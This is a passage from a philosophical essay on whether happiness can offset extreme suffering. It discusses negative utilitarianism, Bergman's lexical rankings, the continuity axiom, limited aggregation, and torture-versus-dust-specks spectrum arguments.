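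Mathison agrees that pain matters more than pleasure, but he thinks the example may compare a great pain with a smaller pleasure. Humans may be unable to feel or imagine any joy as intense as the pain of surgery without anaesthetic. He prefers to compare pains with pains and pleasures with pleasures. Mayerfeld thinks a lifetime of bleak, lonely deprivation would be less bad, as far as suffering goes, than twelve hours of extreme torture. But Mathison would not prefer twelve hours of euphoria to a lifetime of mild pleasure. He concludes that the badness of pain grows faster than its intensity, so that a pain of intensity 20 is more than twice as bad as one of intensity 10, but that the value of pleasure does not grow faster than its intensity. If he is right, the compensation ratio rises as pain gets more intense, but it could still be finite for every pain. Even Mayerfeld's judgement about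 the two drugs is compatible with a ratio of two to one.

The Center for Reducing Suffering changes the example to a choice between heightening the pleasure of a thousand perfectly serene Buddhist monks and anaesthetising a smaller group of surgery patients. The number of monks now seems irrelevant because they lack nothing. This version better supports the idea that creating bliss has no urgency.

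The philosopher Christoph Fehige defends a similar but more precise view, which he calls antifrustrationism. He holds that having a satisfied desire is no better than not having the desire, and that only frustrated desires make the world worse. If a pill gives you a craving for peaches and you then get a peach, Fehige thinks you are no better off than if you had never taken the pill. He concludes that we have "obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers". On this view, pleasure still matters to someone who wants it, because going without would frustrate her. But creating new happy people does not prevent any frustration, so their happiness cannot make up for anyone's torture.

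Antifrustrationism does not automatically favour rescuing the child in Omelas. Rescue would end the city's happiness and frustrate its citizens' desires, and all those frustrations together might be worse than the child's suffering. Vinding points out that leaving the child there for this reason would not involve offsetting, because it would allow one bad to prevent a greater one without compensating for the child's suffering.

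Suffering on Earth horrifies people, but few think it a tragedy that nobody is happy on Mars. This may seem to support Fehige. The philosopher David Benatar's explanation is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. But people who don't mourn the lack of happiness on Mars may still think a happy population there would be good. In one of the surveys by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought it would be good to add one extremely happy person to the world.

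Vinding suggests that happiness and suffering are "orthogonal", like directions at right angles, rather than opposites. Reducing suffering moves someone up out of misery, while adding happiness moves her sideways, which is fine but not urgent. He cites Adam Shriver, who argues from neuroscience that pleasure and pain are two different types of experience rather than two ends of one scale. However, people often make trade-offs between different dimensions, as when someone buying a flat accepts less space for a better location. Orthogonality therefore rules out offsetting only if reducing suffering always takes priority over adding happiness, and this needs a separate argument.

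Epicureans and many Buddhists go further and deny that pleasure improves a state that is already free from pain, fear and boredom. On their view, the states we call neutral usually contain worry or boredom that we don't notice, and pleasure feels like a gain because it removes them. Lukas Gloor defends a related view, tranquilism, on which a state of consciousness is bad if and only if it contains a craving for change. Knutsson thinks that some pleasures of active pursuit are slightly bad, because intense desire is stressful. These views explain why people seek pleasure even if it cannot offset suffering. But they also imply that someone who is perfectly content would gain nothing from a lifetime of bliss.

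### A century of bliss and a pinprick

Many objections to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise the total amount of pain, have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. In *Against negative utilitarianism*, Gustafsson (2022) therefore looked for an objection without such a counterpart. His example, Bliss versus Torture, is a choice between two outcomes in which the same people live equally long. In one, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person gets a century of torture, and everyone else gets a century without pleasure or pain. If the torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks and there are more than a trillion people, the pinpricks add up to more pain than the torture, so a negative utilitarian must choose the outcome with torture.

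This seems absurd. Almost everyone would prefer the bliss for themselves, and the outcome with the bliss is also more equal, has less torture and is better for the worst off. The example also makes the separateness of persons an objection to negative utilitarianism. Negative utilitarians will not let one person suffer for other people's pleasure, yet here they let one person suffer a century of torture to spare others pinpricks.

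In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Vinding answers that the problem arises only for people who think enough pinpricks are worse than torture. Someone who gives torture lexical priority over pinpricks chooses the bliss. If everyone's century of bliss becomes a century of neutral experience, classical utilitarians must choose the torture too. Vinding thinks they avoid choosing torture in the original example only because the bliss happens to be enough to make the other option better.

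He also gives two examples against classical utilitarianism, using "micro pleasures" that are exactly as intense as "micro pains" such as a pinprick. In Torture for Micro Pleasures, one outcome is a neutral century followed by a micro pain for everyone. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else gets fifty years of micro pains and fifty years of micro pleasures, followed by two more micro pleasures. In Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures, one outcome is a neutral century for everyone. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else gets fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure and one micro pleasure. The table shows which views imply that we should choose the outcome with torture if the population is large enough.

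| Choice | Classical utilitarianism | Minimising total pain | Lexical priority for torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss versus Torture | no | yes | no |
| The same without the bliss | yes | yes | no |
| Torture for Micro Pleasures | yes | no | no |
| Torture for Everyone for Micro Pleasures | yes | no | no |

Gustafsson replies that anyone who finds the micro pleasures too slight to outweigh the pinpricks is probably imagining them as too weak. Vinding rightly objects that this assumes what is in dispute. A negative utilitarian could just as well reply that a pain that a pleasure can outweigh is not a genuine pain. But Vinding's examples still differ from Gustafsson's. In Bliss versus Torture, if a century of bliss is worth a pinprick, negative utilitarians choose an outcome that is worse for everyone. In Vinding's examples, classical utilitarians choose an outcome that is worse for one person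 and, by their own count, slightly better for everyone else. The old complaint about sacrificing one person for many is serious, but making everyone worse off seems worse.

Vinding thinks his second example would also be worse for everybody, since most people would refuse fifty years of torture in exchange for fifty years of similarly intense pleasure. He cites Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, in which about 45% would not endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. The sample is small, and such refusals may come from scope neglect. But if these people are right about what is good for them, the micro pleasures benefit no one.

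Vinding also notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would deny that the bliss is better for everyone in Gustafsson's example, because they think a life with no pain is better than one with bliss and a pinprick. This view is consistent, but it implies that a person who could have either a century of bliss that ends with a pinprick or a century of feeling nothing good or bad should choose the second. That is hard to accept, even though the case involves neither torture nor large numbers.

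Someone who thinks happiness can offset a pinprick but not torture has to place some divide between the two. Gustafsson has an example against this view too. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain just below that level. If severe pain has lexical priority, we must choose the century of pain for everyone. Vinding replies that a sharp line is less implausible if it separates real pain from mere discomfort, and that extreme suffering might have priority over mild suffering without any sharp line between them. A line between pain and discomfort, like Klocksiem's, doesn't separate torture from lesser pains, so someone who thinks torture is special needs a divide without a sharp line.

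## Does adding up welfare imply that all suffering can be offset?

Some utilitarians accept that enough happiness would make up for torture only because they think their theory forces them to. Bergman, who would refuse the torture deal, thinks the theory doesn't require this. He breaks total utilitarianism down into five premises: the consequences of an act determine whether it is right, only pleasure and suffering matter, everyone's welfare counts equally, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, and the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum. Under these premises we add up welfare, but they leave open what kind of quantity it is. He argues that we need a sixth premise to conclude that happiness can offset any suffering, which is that amounts of welfare behave like the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on a line.

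Writers often assume at the start that welfare levels are real numbers, because it makes the mathematics easy. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, define total welfare as the usual sum. They note that this makes sense only if welfare levels can be added, so they generally take the levels to be real numbers. The assumption is harmless in their paper, which asks when rival theories agree with additive ones. But anyone who starts from such a definition has already assumed that torture has a finite score, so they cannot use the definition to prove it.

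Bergman accepts that real numbers can represent some aspects of welfare. He thinks that suffering for twice as long is twice as bad, and that fifty people enjoying a massage is 25% better than forty. But he doubts that such precise ratios hold between different intensities, for example that torture is exactly a thousand or a million times as bad as a pinprick.

### From adding to offsetting

The most important assumption is the Archimedean property. A scale has this property if, for any two positive amounts *x* and *y*, some whole number *n* makes *n* times *x* greater than *y*. Volume has it, since enough drops of milk will fill any tank. Derek Parfit compared happiness to milk to explain how a vast number of people with very little happiness each might have more in total than a few very happy people.

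Offsetting follows from the Archimedean property and two other assumptions. The first is a complete order that respects addition, meaning that of any two amounts, one is at least as great as the other, and adding the same amount to both does not change which is greater. The second is that every amount has a negative, so for each bad there is a good of the same size. Now take any bad *b* and any good *g*, however small.

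1. Since *b* is below zero, its opposite, −*b*, is above zero.
2. By the Archimedean property, some number *n* of the goods is worth more than −*b*, so *ng* > −*b*.
3. Adding *b* to both sides gives *ng* + *b* > 0, which means that the bad together with *n* goods is better than nothing.

If every bad has an opposite, then some good offsets it exactly, because *b* + (−*b*) = 0. This doesn't require the Archimedean property, which adds that enough of *any* good, including mild contentment, can offset the bad. So someone who denies that happiness can offset torture must deny the Archimedean property and also deny that there is a joy as good as torture is bad, or at least that such a joy would cancel the torture. Bergman allows for a "divine bliss" that is worth more than any amount of ordinary happiness, but he thinks it would not follow that this bliss could make up for eternal torture.

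Using real numbers to represent value does not guarantee that all suffering can be offset either. Knutsson uses only real numbers but caps the total value of happiness, so some suffering remains beyond compensation. This cap requires giving up simple addition, because the same happy life adds less value the more happy people there already are. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel objects that if extra lives were worth less in a larger population, the value of saving or creating someone here could depend on how many people live on distant planets. Bergman's proposal is more interesting because it keeps simple addition.

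### Worlds as pairs of numbers

Bergman proves his point with a counterexample. He describes each world by two numbers, a count of episodes of extreme suffering and a measure of ordinary welfare. To combine two groups of people, we add each number separately, so (1, 5) and (0, 20) make (1, 25). The world with fewer episodes of extreme suffering is better. If the counts are equal, the world with more ordinary welfare is better.

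| World A | World B | Better world | Which number decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | (1, 1,000,000,000) | A | first |
| (1, 10) | (1, 1,000,000,000) | B | second |
| (2, 1,000,000,000) | (1, −500) | B | first |

In the first row, a billion units of welfare cannot make up for one episode of extreme suffering. Yet this ranking satisfies all five premises. The value of a world is the sum of what its people contribute. The theory is impartial, because swapping two people's lives leaves the sum unchanged. More ordinary welfare is always better, and two episodes of agony are worse than one. The ranking is also complete and transitive. The premises therefore do not imply that all suffering can be offset.

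This proof is valid, but it shows only that the view is consistent. We could also construct a consistent theory on which a single sneeze outranks any amount of ordinary welfare, and nobody would believe it. Whether agony outranks ordinary welfare in this way depends on the evidence about agony, which is mixed. Some utilitarians also reply that "utilitarian" means someone who thinks any bad can be outweighed. They may use the word that way, but then offsetting is part of their definition and they need another argument for it. Nebel sees no good reason why the theory that more welfare is better should exclude rankings on which some bads cannot be outweighed.

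A common objection to rankings like Bergman's is that they sometimes prefer a world with more total suffering because the suffering is of a less important type. In the third row, for instance, the ranking prefers world B even though its ordinary welfare is below zero. Bergman replies that the objection is circular, because we can only say that B contains more total suffering if we have already put both kinds on one scale, and he denies that there is such a scale.

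Instead of pairs, we could use a number system that includes infinite numbers, which are greater than every ordinary number, and infinitesimal ones, which are above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Let *W* be an infinite number and score an episode of agony at −*W*. Then a billion minus *W* is still below zero, so a billion units of happiness do not offset the agony. But 2 − *W* is greater than 1 − *W*, so a little more happiness is still an improvement. Two agonies score −2*W*, which is worse than one. If we used the familiar symbol ∞ instead, a second agony would make no difference, because ∞ + ∞ = ∞. We could also give agony a finite score and treat everyday pleasures as infinitesimal. However, any system that includes −*W* also includes +*W*, which would offset it. To rule out offsetting altogether, we must add the assumption that no amount of happiness reaches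 +*W*.

### Gambles and the continuity axiom

Bentham's Bulldog once objected to Bergman that a famous theorem forces us to use real numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s, and it concerns preferences between gambles. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out its four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. The other two are:

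- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A or else some third thing C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four can give each outcome a real number, called its utility, so that they prefer one gamble to another exactly when its average utility is higher. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, but the numbers are otherwise fixed.

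The numbers come from the continuity axiom. It requires some chance of torture small enough that a gamble between a long happy life and a life of torture is exactly as good as no life at all. Suppose that chance is 1 in 10,000. If we give no life at all a utility of 0 and the happy life a utility of 1, the life of torture must have a utility of −9,999, because the gamble gives 9,999 chances of the happy life for every chance of torture. If we also assume that every happy life adds the same amount, 9,999 happy lives offset one life of torture.

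Bergman was wrong to reply at first that the theorem gives only an order, from which we cannot infer how many times worse one thing is than another. He now rejects continuity instead. On his view, no chance of torture makes the gamble equal to B. If the chance is zero, the gamble is the happy life, which is better than nothing. If the chance is any greater than zero, however small, the gamble is worse than nothing.

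He still has a theory without continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences satisfying the first three axioms still have utilities, but that each utility may be a list of numbers, which we compare in dictionary order. If continuity holds as well, one number is enough. As Shakerinava and colleagues emphasise, this means that any ranking that keeps the other three axioms but cannot be put on a single number line must have this dictionary structure. Pairs like Bergman's are therefore the kind of utility that the standard theory allows once we drop continuity.

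Something similar is true when we combine different people's welfare. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society both satisfy the axioms, and society's preferences match its members' whenever the members agree, the value of an outcome for society is a sum of its values for individuals. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version that needs neither continuity nor completeness. The values it adds up need not be single numbers. In one of their examples, a woman values fame and love infinitely more than money, so money only breaks ties. She finds one unit of fame and one unit of love only roughly comparable, but prefers two units of either to one of the other. If society is made up of people like her, the value of an outcome for society is still a sum of its values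 for them.

### Can someone exploit a person who rejects continuity?

The main reason to accept such axioms is that people who violate them may be open to exploitation. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates transitivity. If they start with A, they will pay a little to swap it for C, a little more to swap C for B, and more again to get A back. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the person ends up with A again but has less money.

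Rejecting continuity does not by itself expose anyone to a sure loss. Someone who ranks worlds by pairs has a complete and transitive ranking, and every trade they accept moves them up in it, so no series of trades between worlds can bring them back to where they started with less money. Gambles complicate this, but Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example there of a ranking that violates only continuity, and grants that no money pump can force a sure loss on someone who holds it.

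Gustafsson's argument for continuity is therefore weaker. Suppose a woman will almost certainly get a happy life but has a tiny chance of torture, and she will pay a fixed fee to remove that chance, however tiny it is. An exploiter can collect the fee while giving up almost nothing, which Gustafsson considers arbitrarily close to pure exploitation. But the woman does get protection from torture for her money. Gustafsson admits that such behaviour may be justified if one outcome is infinitely worse than another, and holds that his argument is compelling for a person with no infinite differences of this kind. Bergman and his critics disagree about whether torture is infinitely worse than a lost fee, so the argument cannot settle their dispute. Her willingness to pay the same fee to remove any chance, however remote, may still seem a fault, but it does not expose her to a sure loss.

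### A difference large enough to matter

The simple ranking by pairs is extreme in another way. Nebel imagines a prisoner who will be tortured for many years. We can either spare him a few hours of agony or cure many people of minor headaches. On the simple ranking, it would be wrong to cure the headaches, however many there are. Nebel thinks either choice is permissible if there are enough headaches. But if we could spare the prisoner a whole year of torture, he thinks it would be wrong to cure any number of headaches instead.

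It is hard to hold both judgements. Suppose that a million people's hours of agony are worse than any number of headaches, but that one person's hour is no worse than ten million headaches. If we add a second person's hour of agony to each side of the latter comparison, two hours are no worse than one hour and ten million headaches. If we instead add ten million headaches to each side, one hour and ten million headaches are no worse than twenty million headaches. By transitivity, two hours are no worse than twenty million headaches. Repeating the step shows that a million hours are no worse than ten trillion headaches, which contradicts the first judgement. This argument, due to Karsten Klint Jensen, appears to force us back to the view that even one hour of agony is worse than any number of headaches.

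The argument relies on transitivity, completeness and separability, the principle that people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Nebel regards transitivity as sacrosanct, and he wants to keep separability because without it we might have to know how well off long-dead people were before deciding what to do today. So he gives up completeness, as Thornley does in the case of the peas and the jelly. In Nebel's own example, neither of two Beatles albums, *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul*, seems better than the other, and this might still be true if the band had improved *Revolver* by adding another great song.

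On his lexical-threshold view, welfare has an important and a trivial dimension, and two thresholds govern trade-offs between them. The first, Δ, is the size that a difference in what matters most must exceed in order to outweigh any difference in trivial things. The second, δ, is the amount of trivial welfare that a difference of exactly Δ can outweigh. One outcome is at least as good as another if one of these conditions holds:

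- it is better in the important dimension by more than Δ;
- it is at least as good in both dimensions;
- it is better in the important dimension and worse in the trivial one, and the ratio of the important gain to the trivial loss is greater than Δ/δ.

Nebel does not say what belongs in each dimension, and his main aim is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the important dimension contains only agony, and let Δ be 10 units of agony and δ be 1,000 units of ordinary happiness. The table compares combinations of agony and happiness with having neither.

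| Agony | Happiness | Simple ranking by pairs | Lexical-threshold view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | worse than nothing | worse than nothing |
| 5 | 600 | worse than nothing | neither better nor worse |
| 5 | 1 billion | worse than nothing | neither better nor worse |
| 12 | 1 billion | worse than nothing | worse than nothing |

In the first row, 5 divided by 400 is 0.0125, which is more than Δ/δ (0.01), so the agony is decisive. In the second row, the ratio is about 0.008, so the two outcomes are incomparable. Without the second threshold, the view would absurdly imply that any agony of 10 units or less fails to outweigh even the smallest pleasure, so 5 units of agony with one sweet would be no worse than nothing.

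Unlike the simple ranking, Nebel's view allows reasonable trade-offs when the agony is small, while still implying that no amount of happiness can compensate for a large amount of agony. But even when the agony is small, no amount of happiness makes the package better than nothing. In the third row, a billion units of happiness only make it no worse than nothing. The view also always permits relieving one second of agony instead of any number of headaches, which some people will find too generous to the person in agony.

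Nebel's view faces a more serious difficulty when choices come one after another. If we can relieve the prisoner for only a few hours at a time, the view permits us to cure headaches instead each time. After enough such choices, he has suffered a year of torture that we could have prevented, although it would have been wrong to trade that year for headaches all at once. The view gives the right answer only if we treat the separate choices as one.

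Giving up completeness also exposes people to a new money pump. Someone who cannot rank the albums might swap the improved *Revolver* for *Rubber Soul*, then *Rubber Soul* for the original *Revolver*, and end up with a worse version of what they had. They can avoid this by remembering what they gave up and refusing the second swap. Gustafsson doubts that rationality requires them to refuse, since at that point they do not prefer *Rubber Soul* to the album on offer. He thinks money pumps give a compelling argument for completeness but only a nearly compelling one for continuity. If he is right, Nebel avoids the extremeness of the simple ranking by giving up the axiom that is easier to defend.

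Mogensen shows that even without completeness, his argument for lexical threshold negative utilitarianism still yields a weaker conclusion: there is some number of tortured lives that no quantity of good lives can make up for, though it may take more than one tortured life.

### When small claims do not add up

Limited aggregation is another way to reject simply adding up welfare. Its supporters compare what each person stands to gain or lose, and hold that many trivial claims do not combine to outweigh a grave one. In Scanlon's example, a technician is injured in a transmitter room during a televised match. His injury won't get worse if we wait an hour for the match to end, but Scanlon still thinks we should interrupt the broadcast at once to rescue him, however many viewers would miss fifteen minutes of it.

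A lexical ranking could deliver the same verdict by treating the technician's pain as worse than any amount of disappointment among the viewers. But the two approaches disagree in other cases. Suppose one person had to choose between an hour of torture and a million mild headaches spread over a very long life. Limited aggregation only restricts adding up different people's claims, so it gives no reason to think the torture worse, while a lexical ranking does. The approaches may also disagree if a stranger's torture comes with a million wonderful lives. Each of those people has a great deal at stake, so limited aggregation may let their claims add up and allow the happiness to offset the torture.

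Economists have tried to state such views precisely and found that two modest principles conflict. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2023) combines a principle of non-aggregation with a principle of aggregation. The first holds that a large gain for one badly off person outweighs a tiny loss for each of any number of well-off people. The second holds that a small loss for one person does not outweigh larger gains for at least some fixed number of others, such as a hundred.

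Suppose there are 60 badly off and 66,000 well-off people. We give each badly off person in turn 10 units of welfare, each time taking 0.1 from every well-off person. Every step is acceptable by the first principle, and each well-off person loses 6 in total. Next, we take 1 unit from a badly off person to give 5 units to each of a hundred well-off people. We do this eleven times for each badly off person, with a new hundred each time, and every step is acceptable by the second principle. Overall, each badly off person has gained 10 and lost 11, and each well-off person has lost 6 and gained 5, so everyone is worse off by 1. But if no step made things worse, transitivity implies that the final outcome is at least as good as the first, which is absurd.

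Sakamoto avoids this result by replacing the fixed number with a share of the population. If a small loss must be accepted only when at least 20% of everyone gains, the argument that uses a new hundred people at each step fails, because groups that large would overlap and the well-off would gain far more than they lost. He proves that this version is compatible with non-aggregation. But whether 200 people's gains are numerous enough to count then depends on how many others exist, including people the choice does not affect. Nebel gave up completeness to avoid this kind of dependence.

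A stronger version of the first principle leads back to lexical priority, this time for the worst-off person instead of the worst pain. It says that any gain for a worse-off person, however comfortable they already are, outweighs small enough losses for any number of better-off people. Given a few standard conditions, including that copying the whole population should not change the ranking, Sakamoto proves that we must then rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, and look at the next worst-off only to break ties. Scanlon and Voorhoeve have proposed methods that respect non-aggregation without this result, but those methods violate transitivity.

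## Can a line be drawn where offsetting stops?

Anyone who thinks that happiness can offset a headache but not torture has to account for the pains in between. A long series of pains runs from torture to a headache, each only slightly milder than the one before. If happiness can offset the pains at one end but not those at the other, there seems to be a point where a barely noticeable change in pain determines whether happiness can offset it. Critics of this threshold view find such a point incredible. Their main argument grew out of a puzzle about harms alone.

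### Torture and dust specks

On 30 October 2007 the blogger Eliezer Yudkowsky asked his readers whether they would prefer that one person suffer fifty years of horrible torture or that 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye, just large enough to notice. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes in it. Yudkowsky stipulated that the specks have no further effects, such as car crashes. Most early commenters chose the specks. The economist Robin Hanson called torture the obvious answer, and Yudkowsky later defended that choice too.

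The philosopher Alastair Norcross defended a similar conclusion in the 1990s, that enough mild headaches would be worse than one person's death. He pointed out that we accept speed limits high enough to cause deaths because lower limits would inconvenience many people. The comparison is imperfect, since each driver runs only a small risk and nobody knows in advance who will die.

The spectrum argument supports such conclusions without relying on reactions to enormous numbers. Larry Temkin published a version in 1996, based on an example by Stuart Rachels, who published his own in 1998. They imagined a series of pains beginning with torture, in which each pain is slightly less intense but much longer than the one before. Each pain seems worse than its predecessor, yet the last, a very long mild pain, seems better than the torture. Rachels and Temkin took this as a reason to doubt that "better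 than" is transitive, though Temkin does not consider it decisive. Norcross and Yudkowsky keep transitivity and conclude that the last pain is worse than the torture.

Bentham's Bulldog gave a version in March 2026 that spreads the pain over more people instead of more time. Its premises are transitivity and what he calls Replacement, the claim that making some suffering slightly less intense but inflicting it on vastly more people makes things worse. In his example, one person sits in water at 200 degrees, which must mean Fahrenheit (about 93 degrees Celsius). A hundred people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse again. Getting down to 105 degrees, the temperature of an uncomfortably hot bath, takes 9,500 steps of 0.01 degrees. Each step multiplies the number of people by 100, so the last outcome has 10^19,000 people in hot baths.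 If every step makes things worse, then by transitivity that outcome is worse than one person in near-boiling water.

Some readers objected that slightly cooler water need not hurt less. But if a step leaves the pain unchanged, it is even more plausible, because a hundred times as many people suffer the same pain. Others thought the argument requires an exact measure of pain, but it only requires a judgement about each pair of neighbouring cases. This also makes scope neglect less of a worry, because nobody has to imagine 10^19,000 people to judge that a hundred victims are worse than one. The later steps do, however, apply that judgement to groups too large to imagine.

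Paul Gowder objected that Yudkowsky's answer rests on intuition as much as the opposite answer does. In *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks we can use some intuitions to correct others. Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to trust the premises over the verdict about specks. If our intuitions are right 90% of the time and a principle covers a hundred cases, even a true principle will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. However, many people also deny that any number of hiccups, itches or mild headaches could outweigh torture, so the specks case is not the only apparent counterexample.

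### From specks to happiness

The spectrum argument applies to offsetting only if we add a third premise, that enough happiness could offset all the hot baths. The torture is less bad than the baths, so the torture with that happiness is better than the baths with the same happiness, which is no worse than nothing. The happiness therefore offsets the torture too. Someone who thinks that happiness cannot offset any pain will reject the third premise, and the argument gives them no reason to accept it.

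The reasoning also works in reverse. A person who is certain that nothing offsets torture, and who accepts every step, can conclude that nothing offsets a large enough number of hot baths. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, an essay by a friend of Bergman's, shows how strange this would be. Suppose people accept a poke with a paperclip in return for ice cream. One such trade is clearly good. But if enough pokes add up to a total that nothing can offset, the same trade becomes bad once enough people make it, even though each of them is glad to. A broken leg ten thousand years ago, or in another galaxy, could also have pushed the total over the limit and made today's trade bad.

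Most defenders of the threshold view therefore insist that mild pains never add up to an extreme one. Thornley, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as EJT, challenged this position in his reply to Bergman. He compared two packages. The first combines the worst suffering that happiness can offset with a population happy enough to make the whole package better than nothing. The second combines the mildest suffering that happiness cannot offset with a population *n* times as good. On the threshold view, the first package is better than nothing and the second is not, so we must choose the first however large *n* is, even though the suffering in the second is only slightly worse. Thornley suggests that the extra value might come from long lives for an enormous number of people who would otherwise die early. If the suffering is a burn, the threshold view then implies that sparing one person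 a slightly hotter fire matters more than all those lives.

Bruce, the friend of Bergman's who proposed testing shorter tortures, described two futures:

- In future A, there are 70 years of suffering beyond the line, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- In future B, the suffering beyond the line ends one hour sooner, but the trillion humans and trillion pigs live in suffering just below the line.

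If suffering beyond the line has lexical priority, B is better, because it contains one hour less of it out of about 614,000. Bruce regards this as an extreme form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the threshold view was supposed to avoid. This result seems worse, because in the Very Repugnant Conclusion there is at least happiness in return for the suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* makes the same point with a mugger who will torture one person unless you inflict slightly milder suffering on a million others. If he then keeps demanding ten more victims, you can never refuse on the lexical view.

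Bergman at first hoped for a theory that would choose A and still refuse to accept torture for the sake of happiness, but the two are hard to combine. If A is better, then an hour of extreme suffering with two trillion happy lives is better than two trillion lives just below the line. Bergman accepts that enough further happiness would offset the lives just below the line, so the same amount, added to the two trillion happy lives, would also offset the hour of extreme suffering.

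He called such objections the strongest against his view and the most likely to change his mind. After more thought, he said he had moved significantly, though "certainly not all the way", towards thinking he was "just being wrong on the metaphysical claim" that some suffering is beyond compensation. He would more or less give up the claim if small physical changes near the line always made only small differences to how the suffering feels, but he had not decided whether they do. He still found it odd that refusing 70 years of torture should commit an ideal being to giving up divine bliss for a barely noticeable relief. The objections do not affect his argument that adding up welfare does not require offsetting, since a theory can be consistent and still draw an implausible line.

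### Giving up transitivity

Rachels and Temkin would accept every step but deny that "better than" is transitive, so the steps would not settle how the first outcome compares with the last. This view carries the risk of exploitation by a money pump, and Bentham's Bulldog gives another reason against it. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Having A and B together seems better than having B and C together, because A is better than B and B is better than C. But both pairs contain B, and C is better than A, so the second pair also seems better than the first. If unrelated goods combine in the ordinary way, each pair would have to be better than the other.

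Nebel (2018) found a problem that matters more for offsetting. Suppose we combine the same amount of joy with each pain in the series, one pain at a time. According to the threshold view, the combination with the long mild pain at the end is good because the joy offsets the pain, but the combination with the torture at the start is not. Somewhere in between, a combination that is not good must be followed directly by one that is. But each pain is worse than the one before it, so the first of these two combinations must be better than the second. That is absurd, since anything better than a good outcome should itself be good.

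This problem arises between two neighbouring pains and doesn't depend on transitivity, so a defender of the threshold view who accepts every step gains nothing by giving up transitivity. They could deny that adding the same joy to two pains leaves their ranking unchanged, but then the joy's value would depend on which of two nearly identical pains comes with it.

Some philosophers explain intransitivity by holding that an outcome's value depends on the alternatives to it, so a pain can be worse in one comparison than in another. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, argues that this view at most allows for intransitivity and does not show that it occurs. Someone who could have any pain in the series would still need a rule for picking one, and *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* points out that several rules are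 available whether or not betterness is transitive.

### When numbers stop adding up

A defender of the threshold view might instead say that one of the steps does not make things worse. This seems to imply that one person's pain is worse than any number of almost identical pains, but Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that it need not. Their *Value Superiority* (2015) calls one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if *some* amount of it is. The same distinction applies to bads. Torture is strongly worse than a headache if one torture is worse than any number of headaches, and weakly worse if some number of tortures, say a thousand, is.

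*Millian Superiorities*, by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, proves that the first pain in a series can be strongly worse than the last without any pain being strongly worse than the next. At some point, though, one pain must be weakly worse than the next. A small model illustrates this with four types of pain, which stand in for a longer series with finer steps. Each extra pain of a given type adds half as much badness as the one before, so the total for that type approaches a limit but never reaches it.

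| Type of pain | One person | Two people | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Severe | 7.5 | 11.25 | 15 |
| Moderate | 5.5 | 8.25 | 11 |
| Mild | 4 | 6 | 8 |

One torture, at 10, is worse than any number of mild pains, whose total never reaches 8. Yet in every row, one pain is less bad than two of the next milder type. The spectrum argument fails in this model at its second step. Two severe pains are worse than one torture, but they total 11.25, which no number of moderate pains reaches. So Replacement holds for single victims but fails for larger groups.

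The model's weakness is that the eleventh torture adds only about 0.01, less than a four-hundredth of what the first mild pain adds. A gentler curve would postpone the problem, but as long as there is a limit, further tortures must eventually add almost nothing. Bentham's Bulldog raises this objection in *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* against Ibrahim Dagher, who defends a limit of this kind while giving about 40% credence to simply adding up harms. On such a view, if many people were being tortured in a distant galaxy, a new torture on Earth would be less bad than a single dust speck in a world with no other suffering. Dagher replies that a later speck can be just as bad as the first if value is not a simple sum. This lets him say that each victim's suffering is equally bad, but the outcome still gets hardly any worse when another person suffers.

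Views without a limit face Jensen's argument about hours of agony and headaches. If we keep transitivity, completeness and separability, a weak difference between two pains turns into a strong one. Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) uses the result of Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to construct lexical views that avoid some of the usual objections, but keeping the weak difference without the strong one still requires giving up one of those three assumptions. Bentham's Bulldog adds that the weak version is also hard to believe, because it implies that we could replace each torture in some large group with a billion slightly milder ones without making things worse.

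The weak version also rules out less offsetting than Bergman wants. It allows happiness to offset one person's torture as long as there is some larger number of tortures that no amount of happiness can offset. Its defenders can therefore accept Thornley's second package when only one person suffers, but they cannot say, as Bergman does, that even one episode is too much for happiness to offset.

### Steps without a verdict

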